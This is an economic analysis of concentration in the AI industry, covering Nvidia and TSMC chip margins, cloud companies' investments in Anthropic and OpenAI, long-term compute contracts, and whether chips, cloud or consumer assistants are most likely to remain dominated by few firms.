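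A company that makes its own inputs can avoid suppliers' markups. 虎嗅网 puts the price of a high-end Nvidia chip at about $30,000 and the margin at 75%, so the chip costs Nvidia about $7,500. A developer that buys one pays a markup of about $22,500, while Google pays Broadcom a smaller markup to help produce its TPUs. This lets Google offer Gemini at a lower price than a rival with equally good engineers could.

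Investment ties the companies together too. Google is among Anthropic's largest investors, sells it computing and competes with it in models. Fortune (2026) also lists Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia as investors, and all three are suppliers. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by April 2026, when it promised up to $25 billion more and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. At Amazon's average cloud margin, that spending would bring in about $39 billion of operating profit, more than the $33 billion Amazon could invest in total. Amazon also raised the value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in one quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

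OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft is even closer. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company.

Deals like these can make demand look larger than it is. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the cloud company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid anything. This was a reasonable worry when developers had little revenue, but Anthropic's customers now pay it $17 billion a quarter, considerably more than it spends on computing.

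Cross-investment also weakens the investor's reason to compete. Suppose Google would earn $40 by winning a business customer for Gemini. If the customer stays with Claude instead, Google earns $10 from Anthropic's computing bill and $3 through its Anthropic shares. Winning the customer is worth only $27 more than losing it, so Google has less reason to cut its price. But the same investments helped pay for a strong rival to Gemini, and without them customers might have had one fewer good model to choose from.

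### Why model shares can mislead

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that regulators should examine the whole network of dependencies rather than the model market alone, because several competing models may rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Google, for example, has 21% of API revenue, the smallest share of the three leaders. Adding Anthropic, which Google partly owns, brings the total to 61%, and also adding OpenAI, which rents some computing from Google, brings it to 88%. These totals exaggerate Google's power because it doesn't control either rival, but 21% understates how much of the market it makes money from.

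API figures also leave out models that companies use in their own products. Ramzanali and Thayer report that more than 43% of Google searches produced an AI Overview by May 2026. With over five trillion searches a year, that is almost six billion AI summaries a day. Many people probably scroll past them, but they are part of how people use AI.

Market share can also overstate a developer's power. Three developers had 88% of revenue, but the leader had an operating margin of −3%, while the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, which supply it, had margins of 39% and 36%. Customers can buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, so Anthropic's share is weak evidence of who controls the relationship with the buyer.

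### The case for chips, cloud and assistants

Chip companies have the largest market shares and the highest margins, and every other layer needs their products. The best counterargument is that Nvidia's customers include Google and Amazon, which can afford to design their own chips, save money on every one they use, and now sell them to others. Search had no equivalent, since no group of Google's users could have built a search engine together. The counterargument is much weaker for TSMC, which also makes chips for Google, Amazon and AMD. If those companies take sales from Nvidia, TSMC makes more chips for them instead.

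The argument for concentration in cloud computing rests on long contracts and customers who can't easily leave. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can still end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

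But these contracts give the two developers a lot of leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the total, and OpenAI owes all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion, so Oracle would be in serious trouble if OpenAI could not pay. Both developers also buy from several clouds, which makes it hard for any one cloud to raise prices much. The cloud market could become less competitive and still have three strong companies, none with more than a third of it.

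Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI computing by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and each new generation of chips to do three to five times as much work per watt, so that the newest chips soon provide more computing than all older ones combined. But Epoch AI finds that the leading developers don't use most of the world's AI computing today, and taking half of new capacity can't raise their share of the total above half. For the forecast to hold, their share of new capacity would have to rise well above half. If it did, control of computing would move from the clouds to two model developers, and the model layer could concentrate for reasons that have little to do with model quality.

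Consumer assistants are the layer most like search. The product is free, most people rely mainly on one, and a company doesn't gain users just by making a cheap copy of the leading model. But there is little evidence of lock-in so far. ChatGPT became the leader without being the default anywhere, and Gemini then caught up with it in monthly users, which no rival has done to Google in search. This suggests that an assistant's position is easier to challenge than a search engine's, although only Google has challenged ChatGPT on that scale.

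### Three different answers

Chip design is the most concentrated layer today by published shares, but it isn't the most likely to stay that way. Nvidia's largest customers are moving part of their spending to their own chips, and the market is growing so quickly that Nvidia's share of sales could fall a long way over the next five years without its revenue declining.

Chip manufacturing is the layer most likely to stay concentrated. It has the highest total of any AI layer in the scoring table, TSMC's closest rivals are tiny by comparison, and TSMC gains from competition among chip designers. The main threats come from outside the market, such as a war over Taiwan or governments that pay for factories elsewhere. TSMC's dominance differs from Google's because TSMC sells to every chip designer and competes with none of them, so one company can make nearly all advanced chips while dozens of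 companies compete in the layers above.

Assistants, browsers and phones most resemble search, and that layer will most likely end up with two large companies rather than one. Two equal firms would give an HHI of 5,000, far above any regulator's threshold but well below the 8,000 in search. A search-like monopoly would require one company to take the other's users, which is unlikely soon because ChatGPT leads in user habits and Google leads in distribution. Google could still gain such a monopoly if assistants come to depend on access to the phone itself, which it can grant to Gemini and limit for others.
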